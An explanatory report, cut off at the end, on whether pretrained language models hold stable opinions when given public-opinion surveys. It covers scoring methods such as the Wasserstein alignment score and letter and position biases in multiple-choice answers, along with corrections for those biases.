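# Whether pretrained language models hold stable opinions on survey questions

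## What it means to survey a base model

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, how a text continues. In pretraining, developers fit the model to a very large body of writing, with prediction as the only goal. They then turn it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions, a phase called post-training. A base model is a model that has been through pretraining but not post-training.

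Researchers have given public-opinion polls and value surveys to base models as well as to finished assistants. They survey base models to learn whether a model already leans towards some answers before anyone trains it to behave in a particular way. The results need interpretation because a base model can continue text from almost any speaker, and a poll question does not specify which one.

### From prediction to assistant

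A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given any stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During pretraining, the training program takes the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next in the document, then adjusts the model to raise it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and 1.39 for a quarter, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

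Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the same opening occurs 100 times in the training text, followed by "yes" 70 times and "no" 30 times. A model that gave "yes" all the probability would receive an unbounded penalty for the 30 exceptions. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, call this task distribution estimation, in which an ideal model reproduces the spread of what people write, including their disagreements.

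Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, use "base model" for a model that has been pretrained but not trained further. Its behaviour looks odd to anyone used to a chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation names George W. Bush, moves on to the governor of Florida and a deadline in a gambling law, and ends by explaining which calendar the year 2009 belongs to. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers the same prompt with two sentences about Bush's presidency.

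Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers apply the same next-token penalty to examples of questions with good answers, so the model learns to respond to a question by answering it. In the next stage, preference tuning, people or other models compare candidate answers and mark the better one. In the classic method, RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers fit a second model to those judgements and use its scores to make well-rated answers more likely. A shorter method, DPO (direct preference optimization), trains the model directly on the compared pairs. The Allen Institute for AI recently used both stages for Olmo 3, an open model family. It pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then applied supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

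Preference tuning rewards individual answers rather than a spread of answers, so, as Wagner and Abend point out, a model maximises its reward by putting all its probability on the best-rated response. In practice, developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which preserves some of the spread. Still, a 70/30 split that counts as a success in pretraining means that an assistant has a 30% chance of giving the less-liked answer.

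### From a question to a distribution

Most of the surveys in this field use one procedure, which this report calls first-token reading. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) applied it to OpinionQA, their collection of US poll questions, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) described its steps in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. The researcher writes a prompt that contains the question, then the options on separate lines labeled A, B, C and so on, and then the word "Answer:". The model computes a probability for each possible next token. The researcher keeps only the probabilities of the option letters and divides each by their total so that they sum to one.

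Take an invented question, "How much should the government do to lower rents?", with invented probabilities:

| Next token | Probability | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| A (a great deal) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B (a fair amount) | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| C (not much) | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| D (nothing at all) | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| E (refuse to answer) | 0.06 | set aside |
| every other token | 0.34 | dropped |

The probabilities of the four substantive letters sum to 0.60. Dividing each letter's probability by this total gives A a share of 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50, and the same calculation gives the other shares. Santurkar and colleagues report refusals separately, as a share of the total probability of all five letters, which here is 0.06 / 0.66, or about 9%.

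The model has not generated any text at this point, so the method takes little compute and can be used on base models, which might otherwise answer the question and then write more questions of their own. But the rescaling hides how much probability the four letters received in total. The last column would look the same if they had received 0.0050, 0.0030, 0.0015 and 0.0005, with the other 99% of the probability on tokens that are not answers.

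The prompt's format is a further complication. Text that lists lettered options and ends in "Answer:" usually belongs to a quiz, where one answer is correct. Wagner and Abend argue that this kind of framing changes the ideal output even when a model was trained purely on prediction. They reason that if the model learned from text written by people trying to be right, a good predictor of that text should concentrate on the most likely answer. The format may therefore elicit that answer instead of the spread of opinion a pollster wants.

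### One respondent or a population

The 50/30/15/5 split in the example can be read in two ways. It could describe a single respondent who leans towards "a great deal" without being sure, or it could be a prediction that half of the people who might be answering would choose "a great deal". A group of people who are each certain but disagree with one another can produce the same numbers as one person who is undecided.

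Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) treat each model as a single respondent in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They gave 28 models 1,367 moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. In about half the scenarios, one action was plainly better (braking for a pedestrian rather than hitting them). In the rest, neither action was plainly better (whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life). They let the models write answers, sorted the text into the two actions, and treated entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers were spread, as the model's uncertainty. Most models were uncertain in the ambiguous scenarios and chose the commonsense action in the clear ones, roughly as one would hope a person would.

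Scherrer and colleagues presented each scenario in six forms, combining three wordings with two orders of the actions. Averaging over the forms gives the same 50/50 result for a model that splits evenly between the two actions in every form and a model that is certain of one action in three forms and certain of the other in the remaining three. The second model is reacting to the form of the question and is not uncertain in the ordinary sense. They therefore report the spread of answers within each form separately from the agreement between forms.

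A spread of answers is not a defect on the population reading, since people disagree. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of getting a distribution of opinion from a model. In emulation, the model answers many times as an individual participant, and the researchers count the answers. In estimation, the model states what percentage of people would choose each option. The researchers compared three base models with their post-trained versions on economic questions from a US poll. The base models came closer to the public's answers when emulating, while the post-trained models were generally better at estimating percentages.

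Different methods of surveying the same model can give different results. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) asked three post-trained models to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical member of a given country, and compared the letter probabilities with the percentages the models wrote down. The most likely answer differed on 37% of the questions. All three models were assistants, so the figure does not carry over to base models, but it is a good reason to check how a study obtained its distribution before interpreting it.

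The population reading fits the training of base models better, but pretraining estimates the distribution of text, and people do not write down their views in proportion to how many hold them. Wagner and Abend cite the finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. A base model's answer is at best a forecast of what people would write in a document like the prompt, and that forecast can be accurate and perfectly stable without being anyone's opinion.

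### Four tests of a stable opinion

Surveying a model doesn't require settling whether it believes anything. Santurkar and colleagues use the term "LM opinions" for brevity and say in a footnote that they do not regard models as having opinions of their own. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares the practice to inferring a legislator's ideology from roll-call votes, since what is measured is a pattern of expressed positions. Here, a stable opinion means a tendency to answer according to a question's content, which persists when the question changes in ways that don't affect that content.

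The simplest test is to reorder the answer options. If "a great deal" moves from A to D, the probability the model assigned to A should move to D. A model that favours the letter A, or whichever option comes first, will fail this test, and these order and label effects are large.

Researchers can test a model's consistency by paraphrasing a question, which should leave the answer unchanged, or by negating it, which should reverse the answer. For example, a respondent who agrees that the government should cap rents ought to disagree that it should leave them uncapped. Negation is the less common check, but it catches a model that habitually agrees, which paraphrasing does not. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, measured consistency across paraphrases, related questions, answer formats and translations, but did not include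 reversed questions. They found models relatively consistent on all four measures, and base models more consistent than fine-tuned ones.

An answer persists across contexts if it stays the same when something around the question changes, such as the language or the text that comes before it. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found that in disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to side with the country whose language the prompt used. On a few issues, however, including the blockade of Qatar, no prompting technique changed the models' stance.

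This test is hard to apply fairly to a base model. Everything earlier in the text is evidence about who is writing, and a good predictor should use it. If the preceding lines read like a trade-union newsletter, the model's prediction for the rent question should change. A base model that changes its answer with the apparent speaker is therefore doing what its training rewarded, though the change also shows that the answer belongs to the speaker and not to the model. A changed answer is stronger evidence against a stable opinion when the added context carries no hint about the speaker, but this is difficult to arrange because even the choice of language is a hint.

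The last test is whether a model's answer fits its answers to related questions. Among people, knowing one answer helps to predict others. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, asked four post-trained models 143 World Values Survey questions many times, treated each conversation as one respondent, and computed how strongly the answers to each pair of questions correlated. One Mistral model matched average American answers about as well as Western countries match each other, but its pattern of correlations lay 1.62 from the American one on a scale where human populations differ from each other by 0.64 to 0.95. Its answers were too strongly correlated, more like a stereotype's than a person's. A model can therefore fail this test with correlations that are too strong as well as too weak.

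A model that fails one of these tests may pass the others. For example, it may have a strong bias toward the letter A and a weaker preference for one answer's content, which averaging over all the orders would reveal. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes a similar distinction for assistants. It tests whether answers survive changes of format and, separately, whether a model's closeness to a culture on some issues predicts closeness on others. The five models it tested did badly on both. A model can also pass without having an opinion. If it gives every option the same probability regardless of reordering, paraphrase, negation or context, its answers are stable, but stability only matters when the model favors some answer.

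### Before or after post-training

Almost everyone uses assistants, but researchers run these tests on base models to find out where an assistant's preferences come from. If coherent preferences appear only after post-training, prediction training alone did not produce them, and researchers should look for their source in the developers' examples and ratings. If the preferences appear earlier, post-training starts from a model that already has them, and developers who never examine the base model do not know what they are reinforcing or working against. An intermediate possibility follows from Marks and colleagues' proposal that pretraining supplies a repertoire of personas, or characters whose text the model can continue, and that post-training selects and refines one of them. A base model could then have the makings of a preference without the model as a whole preferring anything.

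The line between pretraining and post-training has also become less clear than the definitions suggest. Between the two, the Olmo 3 team trained its base models on another 100 billion tokens in a stage called "midtraining". Ettinger and colleagues say they deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in this stage to prepare the models for post-training. A lean in such a base model's survey answers could therefore come from the web at large or from text already written in the manner of an assistant. The team has released its intermediate checkpoints, so at least for Olmo 3, researchers can give the model the same survey before and after midtraining.

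## Comparisons with public-opinion polls

Pollsters have asked thousands of people the same questions, so researchers can check whose answers a model's answers resemble. Most such comparisons follow OpinionQA, which Santurkar and colleagues released in 2023. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the foundational contribution.

### The OpinionQA questions and models

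OpinionQA contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls in the American Trends Panel, a survey series run by the Pew Research Center. The questions cover topics including guns, privacy, health and personal relationships, and each poll had thousands of US respondents. Because Pew recorded respondents' demographic details with their answers, Santurkar and colleagues could work out how the whole sample answered each question and how each of 60 groups answered it, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over. They used weights to correct for uneven sampling where Pew supplied them.

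Santurkar and colleagues put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, ranging from 350 million to 178 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They classed four as base models: OpenAI's ada and davinci, and AI21's j1-grande and j1-jumbo. The other five, including OpenAI's text-davinci-003, had received further training on human feedback. The researchers call this grouping rough. All nine models are now obsolete. By early 2024 OpenAI no longer offered the original davinci, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) warns that it is hard to confirm whether its replacement, davinci-002, is a base model.

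### The alignment score

Many poll questions have ordered answers, but many standard measures for comparing answer distributions, including the Kullback-Leibler divergence, ignore that order. One Pew question asks how much the ease of legally obtaining guns contributes to gun violence, with the options "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all". Suppose everyone in a group chose "a great deal", while one model put all its probability on "a fair amount" and another put all of it on "not at all". The first model is closer to the group, but these measures would give both models the same score.

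Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the 1-Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. They number the options 1, 2, 3, 4 and calculate the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving all the probability by one option counts as a distance of 1. In the example, the first model is at a distance of 1 from the group and the second is at a distance of 3. They leave out refusals, and if the last option is a hedge such as "neither", they place it at the average position of the others.

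To get a score between 0 and 1, they divide the distance by the largest possible distance, subtract the result from 1, and average over all the questions:

A(D₁, D₂; Q) = (1/|Q|) × Σ [1 − WD(D₁(q), D₂(q)) / (N − 1)]

Here D₁ and D₂ are the two sets of answer distributions, Q is the set of questions, WD is the Wasserstein distance on question q, and N is the number of answer options, excluding refusal. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

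The paper includes real model output for the gun question. When prompted to answer as a Democrat, text-davinci-003 assigned log probabilities of −0.6, −0.8, −13.4 and −14.8 to the four answer letters. Exponentiating and rescaling these gives about 55% for "a great deal", 45% for "a fair amount" and almost 0% for the other two answers. The table shows this distribution alongside one for an invented group of people and an even split.

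| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, as a Democrat | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Invented group | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Even split | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The distance is the sum of the probability that has to cross each boundary between options, working from the left. The model has 0.55 on the first option and the group has 0.40, so 0.15 has to cross the first boundary. The model has 1.00 on the first two options combined and the group has 0.70, so 0.30 has to cross the second. The model has 1.00 on the first three and the group has 0.90, so 0.10 has to cross the third. The total is 0.55 steps out of a possible 3, which gives an alignment of 1 − 0.55/3, or about 0.82.

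The same sum for the even split gives 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.50 steps and an alignment of about 0.83. A model with no preference therefore scores slightly closer to this group than one with a definite preference. When the options are evenly spaced, an even split never scores below 0.5 on a question, and it scores exactly 0.5 only if everyone in the group chose the same extreme option. So an alignment of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds. *SimBench* (2025), a later benchmark that reuses 736 of the OpinionQA questions, avoids this problem by scoring a model on how much it improves on a uniform guess.

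### Which groups the answers resembled

None of the nine models matched the US public well. Santurkar and colleagues calculated the same score between each of the 60 groups and the public as a whole, and every group was closer to the public than any model. On most topics the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

The base models' scores hardly differed from one political group to another. Ada scored 0.822 with moderates and 0.791 with people who call themselves very liberal. If every question had four options, ada's answers would be on average 0.53 of an option away from the moderates' answers and 0.63 of an option away from those of the very liberal. The difference between these distances, about a tenth of an option, is small compared with either distance, so it seems a stretch to say that ada holds a political position.

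A model's distances to two groups cannot differ by more than the distance between the groups themselves, and American demographic groups answer many Pew questions in much the same way. A small average difference between these distances could therefore come from a model that leans clearly toward one group on the few questions that do divide people, or equally from a model that leans toward neither group.

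With that caution, the base models were most aligned with people on lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Roman Catholics. The feedback-tuned models shifted towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Every model represented people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons poorly. In a later policy brief, Santurkar and colleagues also list people who regularly attend religious services as poorly represented. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for much of this, which is that base models seem to favour the groups whose own answers are most evenly spread.

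Text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 with liberals and 0.661 with the very conservative, a gap about twice the size of ada's. But its answers were further than ada's from those of both liberals and conservatives, and its score with liberals was lower than ada's score with the very liberal. One reason is that its answers were far more uniform than those of any real group, which sharply lowers the alignment score. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, for example, and Santurkar and colleagues conclude that it tends to express only the dominant view of certain groups.

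*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) applied the same score to seven reward models, which rate candidate answers during preference tuning, and found the low-income pattern again. Overall alignment with people depended mostly on the reward model, but the order of the groups was much more consistent. On OpinionQA, the rank correlation between pairs of reward models averaged 0.67, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. It reached 0.91 among income groups and fell to 0.05 for US citizenship. The seven models aligned best with people from the American South with less formal education, and people earning under $30,000 also ranked well.

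Reward models, which developers train on human preferences, look more like the base models of 2023. This suggests that feedback doesn't simply pull models towards educated and wealthy people. Yang interprets the reward models' shared ranking as a common social bias. That may be right, but the seven models could also agree because of something about the groups' answers, which are the same in every comparison.

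### Steering and consistency across topics

After polling the models with no hint about who was speaking, Santurkar and colleagues tried to steer them towards particular groups, such as Democrats, in three ways. The first put an already answered poll question before the real one, so that the text showed a respondent who had picked "Democrat". The second used a short self-description ("In politics today, I consider myself a Democrat"). The third told the model to answer as if it were a Democrat.

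Steering moved most models a little closer to the target group's opinions, but it eliminated none of the gaps between groups. In their policy brief, Santurkar and colleagues describe the improvement as roughly constant across groups. A model that was closer to liberals than to conservatives before steering became somewhat better at representing both, but still represented liberals better.

These improvements are smaller than one would expect from a base model. Prediction training rewards a model for following cues about the speaker, so its answers should change a lot, at least on questions where the parties disagree. The model may have a view of its own that the prompt doesn't override, but models of that generation more likely made poor use of the information. Even text-davinci-003, which answered the gun question confidently, gave a distribution far narrower than one would expect from a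 whole party.

Finally, Santurkar and colleagues tested whether a model resembles the same groups from one topic to the next. They sorted the questions into 23 broad topics and found that it did not do so reliably. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were liberal on the whole but expressed conservative views on some topics, including religion. This counts against reading a single overall score as an ideology, which would require consistent answers across subjects. It does not show that the answers are noise, since people are inconsistent too, as the researchers point out.

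### The same comparison across countries

OpinionQA is in English and covers only Americans. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA. Of its 2,556 questions, 2,203 come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and values. For each country, they compared the model's distribution of answers with the percentage of people who chose each option.

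Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the mean Kullback-Leibler divergence of the two distributions from their average. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, it ignores the order of the options. This suits questions such as whether divorce is acceptable, unacceptable or not a moral issue. On a scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", however, it treats a mismatch between neighbouring options the same as one between opposite ends.

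The study reports on only one model, which was not a base model because Anthropic had tuned it with RLHF and Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model against a written list of principles. When asked the questions as written, the model gave answers most similar to those of people in the USA, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its answers were also much more concentrated on a single option than those of any population. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it.

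Asking the model how someone from a given country would respond moved its answers towards that country's, but often too far. About 31% of Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, but the model, answering as a Russian, gave that option a probability of 73.9%. Translating the questions had less effect. When asked in Russian, the model still answered more like Americans than like Russians. However, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) later found in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* that matching the prompt's language to the questionnaire's steered models towards the corresponding country better than existing methods did.

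In a footnote, Durmus and colleagues say they also varied the amount of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. This is weak evidence that the Western lean came from pretraining, where most of the text was in English. Determining what pretraining contributed would require a base model's own answers.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* reported those answers the next year. It tested base models on the 741 GlobalOpinionQA questions that both Americans and Japanese had answered. Three sample questions with answers came before each one, to show the model that it should reply with a letter. The researchers averaged five runs with randomly chosen sample answers, so that the samples would not push the model towards one letter. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distances for the four models they could be sure were base models; lower means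 closer.

| Base model | USA | Japan | Germany | USA, after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Three of the four are closest to the USA, by margins of 0.02 to 0.04, and Gemma is closest to Japan. The American and Japanese publics are only 0.26 apart on the same measure, so each model is further from both countries than the countries are from each other. This is much like ada's position among American political groups. If pretraining gave these models a national outlook, it barely registers here. (Their post-trained versions were further from all three countries.)

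### What closeness to a group leaves open

The last column of the table shows a control for how widely the models spread their answers. The base models spread theirs more widely than the human populations did, and a wide spread can earn a fair score by itself. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* therefore randomly shuffled each model's probabilities among the options, which keeps the spread the same but breaks any link between a probability and its answer. Shuffling moved every base model in the table further from the American answers, by between 0.07 and 0.14. The paper tentatively concludes that spread accounts for some of the similarity but perhaps not all of it.

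The remainder may not be opinion either, because shuffling separates the probabilities from their positions in the list as well as from their answers. Suppose that, across a survey, people choose the first option more often than the last only because of how pollsters tend to order the options. A model that favours the letter A regardless of the question would then match people better than chance, and shuffling would remove that advantage just as it would remove one that reflected opinion.

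A poll comparison establishes how close a model's answers are to a group's, under one prompt and one measure. That may be most of what matters to someone who wants to use a model as a stand-in for survey respondents, and the results above are discouraging for that use. A comparison can also show that a model is unrepresentative. If its answers are further from the public's than those of every one of 60 demographic groups, it is not giving a representative sample of American opinion.

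An alignment score can't show that the match between a model's answers and a group's comes from the content of the questions. For example, one OpinionQA item in *SimBench* asks, "How would you describe your household's financial situation?", with options from living comfortably to being unable to meet basic expenses. A base model has no household, but its answers might still match those of people on low incomes. It may have predicted a low-income writer, spread its probability evenly over a question on which low-income people happen to be divided, or given certain option letters more probability regardless of their content. The alignment score would be the same in each case. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that reorders the options without changing their content. Santurkar and colleagues did this as a robustness check and reported that their results held.

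## Experiments on the order and labelling of answers

A model can assign an option more probability because of its content, its place in the list (position bias) or its letter or number (label bias). Order affects people's answers too, so pollsters give different respondents different orders. Researchers can also vary the order for a model, with the advantage that, unlike a person, it retains nothing from the previous version of the question.

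### Separating the letter from the content

Suppose a researcher asks a model about a policy, with the options "Support" and "Oppose". The researcher asks in both orders but always labels the first option A and the second B.

| Version | "Support" | "Oppose" | Letter A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Support, B. Oppose | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| A. Oppose, B. Support | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.575 | 0.425 | 0.775 |

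The model appears to be a strong supporter in the first version and an opponent in the second. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues define A-bias as the average probability of the letter A minus 1/k, where k is the number of options. Each option is labelled A equally often, so a model that followed only the content would give A an average probability of exactly 1/k. Here the A-bias is 0.775 − 0.5 = 0.275. "Support" averages only 0.075 more than an even split, so the letter affects the answer far more than the content does.

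This experiment can't tell whether the model favours the letter A or the first place, because A always comes first. To separate them, the researcher also shuffles the letters, which gives two more versions:

| Version | "Support" | "Oppose" |
|---|---|---|
| A. Support, B. Oppose | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| A. Oppose, B. Support | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| B. Support, A. Oppose | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| B. Oppose, A. Support | 0.70 | 0.30 |

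Over the four versions, the letter A averages 0.70, while the option listed first and "Support" each average 0.575. The original A-bias of 0.275 therefore consists of a label bias of 0.20 and a position bias of 0.075. The model still has its small preference for "Support".

### A-bias in practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran the first kind of experiment on 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters. They used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. For questions with up to six options, they tested every possible order, except with OpenAI's models, where cost limited them to 50 orders per question.

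All 43 models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which almost always gave the same letter. Models trained with instruction tuning or RLHF were about as biased as base models. The researchers point out that reversing the two answers to the question about a person's sex could make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, seem to represent a mostly female population instead of a mostly male one.

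These questions ask about facts, such as health insurance and income, not opinions. But the researchers got very similar results when they repeated the experiments with the poll questions from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, leaving out OpenAI's models.

They then shuffled the answers' letters as well as their order, testing five families of mostly older models on 3,000 random arrangements of each question. Most questions showed both a position bias and a label bias, which is a preference for a letter such as A even when it is not the first option. Label bias was more common than position bias, shrank less as models grew, and remained common at every size.

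Their explanation is that "A" is also a word that often begins English sentences. To test this, they replaced the letter B with I, which begins sentences even more often, and the small models then favoured I over A. In a further test, they used letters that are about equally common in written English, starting with R, S, N and L. Label bias became somewhat less common, but position bias became much stronger in models of all sizes. Without a familiar letter to favour, the models relied more on the order of the options, not on their content.

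Some models favour a letter other than A. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Zheng and colleagues gave models 1,000 four-option questions, with the correct answers spread evenly over the letters. LLaMA-30B, a base model, chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an assistant, chose C most often, at 32.3%, and A 22.5% of the time. Its A-bias would be slightly negative, although it clearly favours C, so a low A-bias does not show that a model is free of label bias.

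### Comparison with human respondents

Order effects alone do not show that a model lacks opinions, because people show them too. According to the survey research that Didenko and colleagues review, people tend to favour the first options when they read a list (primacy) and the last ones when they hear it (recency), though some researchers think primacy makes little practical difference in questionnaires. Models might have picked up these tendencies from human text.

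Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, tested whether models react to changes in wording as people do, using 2,578 pairs of questions based on Pew polls. In some pairs, the second version included a change known to shift people's answers, such as reversing the options or turning a neutral question into a leading one ("Wouldn't you agree that..."). In others, it had typos or scrambled letters inside words, which don't affect people's answers. A model that responded like people would therefore change its answers only in the first group. The researchers collected 50 valid answers to each version from nine models and found that none consistently behaved like people, though the base version of Llama 2 70B came closest.

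The table gives the average change in percentage points for the Llama 2 models. A positive number is a change in the same direction as in humans, and an asterisk marks a change that is not statistically significant.

| Change to the question | 7B base | 13B base | 70B base | 7B chat | 13B chat | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading wording | 1.9 | −11.9 | 7.3 | 1.1* | 1.9* | 11.1 |
| Options reversed | 24.9 | 45.8 | 5.1 | −9.8 | −9.3 | −0.5* |
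| Middle option added or removed | 1.1* | −3.5 | 12.2 | 20.1 | 21.3 | 26.5 |
| "Don't know" added | 4.3 | 4.1 | 2.4 | −1.3* | −0.2* | 1.6 |
| "Forbid" in place of "allow" | −60.4 | −55.1 | −42.2 | −7.1* | −7.3* | 4.0* |

The last row is the most revealing. Tjuatja and colleagues (2023) printed one of its question pairs in an earlier version of the paper. The first question is whether technology companies should take steps to restrict false information online, and the second is whether they should be forbidden from doing so. "Yes" is option A both times. A person who opposes such restrictions should answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. The score is the percentage of "no" answers to the first question minus the percentage of "yes" answers to the second. People are a little more reluctant to forbid something than to say it should not be allowed, so their score is positive. A model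 that always answered A would score −100.

The base models scored from −42 to −60, as would be expected if they often answered "yes" to both questions in a pair. The cause could be a preference for the letter A, a preference for the first option or a tendency to agree, and the design does not distinguish them. If any of these is the cause, it would be wrong to read the answer to either question alone as a view on the policy. Part of the effect may come from the wording of the questions, since a few of the 40 pairs differ in more than the verb. One pair asks about advertisers in the first version and about employers who track attendance in the second.

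The row for reversed options is harder to interpret. As the paper describes its formula, the score compares how often a model chooses the last option after that option is moved to the top with how often it chose the original first option. A model that always chose A would score zero, so 45.8 does not directly measure how strongly a model favours the first position.

The chat models were less affected than the base models by several of the changes that influence people, but more affected by the typos and scrambled words. These had a stronger effect on the chat version in 21 of the 27 cases where they significantly affected both a base model and its chat version. The comparison covers only three pairs of models from one family, so the pattern may not hold more widely.

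Tjuatja and colleagues also checked whether more confident answers changed less, as they do among people. On the "forbid" questions, the base models' most confident answers tended to change most. The correlation between how evenly a model spread its answers and how much they changed was −0.74 for the 7B and 13B models and −0.63 for the 70B model. This pattern would be expected if the confidence came from a strong pull towards one letter rather than from an opinion.

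### Newer base models

Most of the models above date from 2023 or earlier. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used three later ones, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B Base and OLMo 2 7B. They selected OpinionQA questions on which majorities of two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, take opposite sides. They numbered the options and recorded which number the model gave the highest probability.

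Before any post-training, all three models chose the first option most often on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set, and on every question in most sets. Because the models had not yet been trained to answer in the required format, Liu and colleagues decline to interpret these outputs as values and leave them out of their analysis.

That seems the right decision, though the result does not show that the content had no influence. Recording only the most likely option misses any change in probability that leaves the same option on top. The model in the first worked example would count as choosing A every time, even though moving "Support" from A to B lowers the probability of A from 0.85 to 0.70. The researchers also kept the options in one order for this check, so it does not separate the effect of the number 1 from the effect of being listed first. Still, anyone who scored these base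 models against opinion polls in the usual way would mostly be measuring which answers Pew had listed first.

### What drives the bias, and how well corrections work

A single bias score can hide a difference that matters for opinions. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, rotate the options so that each one appears once under every letter. If a model keeps choosing the same option, its answers to that question fall once on each letter. Any unevenness in the totals must therefore come from questions on which the answer changes. The standard deviation of the letters' shares is exactly the product of two quantities:

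unevenness = flip rate × skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes when the options are reordered. The skew is the standard deviation of the shares of answers that each letter receives, counting only those questions.

Suppose a model changes its answer on 40% of four-option questions, and on those questions it answers A 55% of the time and each other letter 15% of the time. If its remaining answers are spread evenly across the letters, A's share of all answers is 0.60 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.37, and each other letter's share is 0.21. A second model that changes its answer on only 20% of questions, but on those answers A 85% of the time and each other letter 5% of the time, has the same shares. The two models get the same bias score, though the first keeps its answer on 60% of the questions and the second on 80%.

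Ok and colleagues measured the flip rate and the skew in 41 base and post-trained models on 12 benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge and reasoning. The flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Within a benchmark, a model's answers changed mainly on questions where its two leading options were close in probability. The skew instead followed the model's general preference for certain letters, estimated from a separate 5% of the questions. So it seems that reordering the options can change an answer when the model is uncertain, and that the model's letter preference then determines which option it switches to.

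PriDe estimates a model's preference for each letter from a few questions, then divides it out of the answer probabilities for the rest. This reduced the skew towards certain letters by about a third but left the flip rate almost unchanged. Another method asks each question with the options in one order and then in reverse, and multiplies the two probabilities for each option. This removed about a third of the flips and part of the skew. Before correction, moving all the correct answers to a single letter could change a model's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points on average. PriDe reduced this to 9.6 points, the reversal method to 8.2, and the two together to 5.3.

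Reversing the order of the options does not fully cancel letter bias when there are more than two. With four options, reversal pairs A with D and B with C, so it cancels a steady drift from A to D but not a preference for A and D over B and C. About half of a typical letter preference remains. Telling the model that the options are in random order does not remove the bias either, according to the work Didenko and colleagues review. Averaging over every order, which gives what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call the adjusted response, treats all the letters equally but takes many more queries.

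A correction can also make an answer stable without making it right. Reversal raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it added 6.2 points to the share of questions on which a model consistently chose the same wrong option. In about nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already been choosing that option more often than any other, so the correction strengthened a weak tendency. Unlike a knowledge test, an opinion survey has no answer key to check against, so a researcher could easily report the newly stable answer as a firm view.

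### No opinion, or trouble with the format?

A base model with a large A-bias may have no leaning on the question, and the letter then determines its answer. It may instead have a leaning that this format doesn't elicit.

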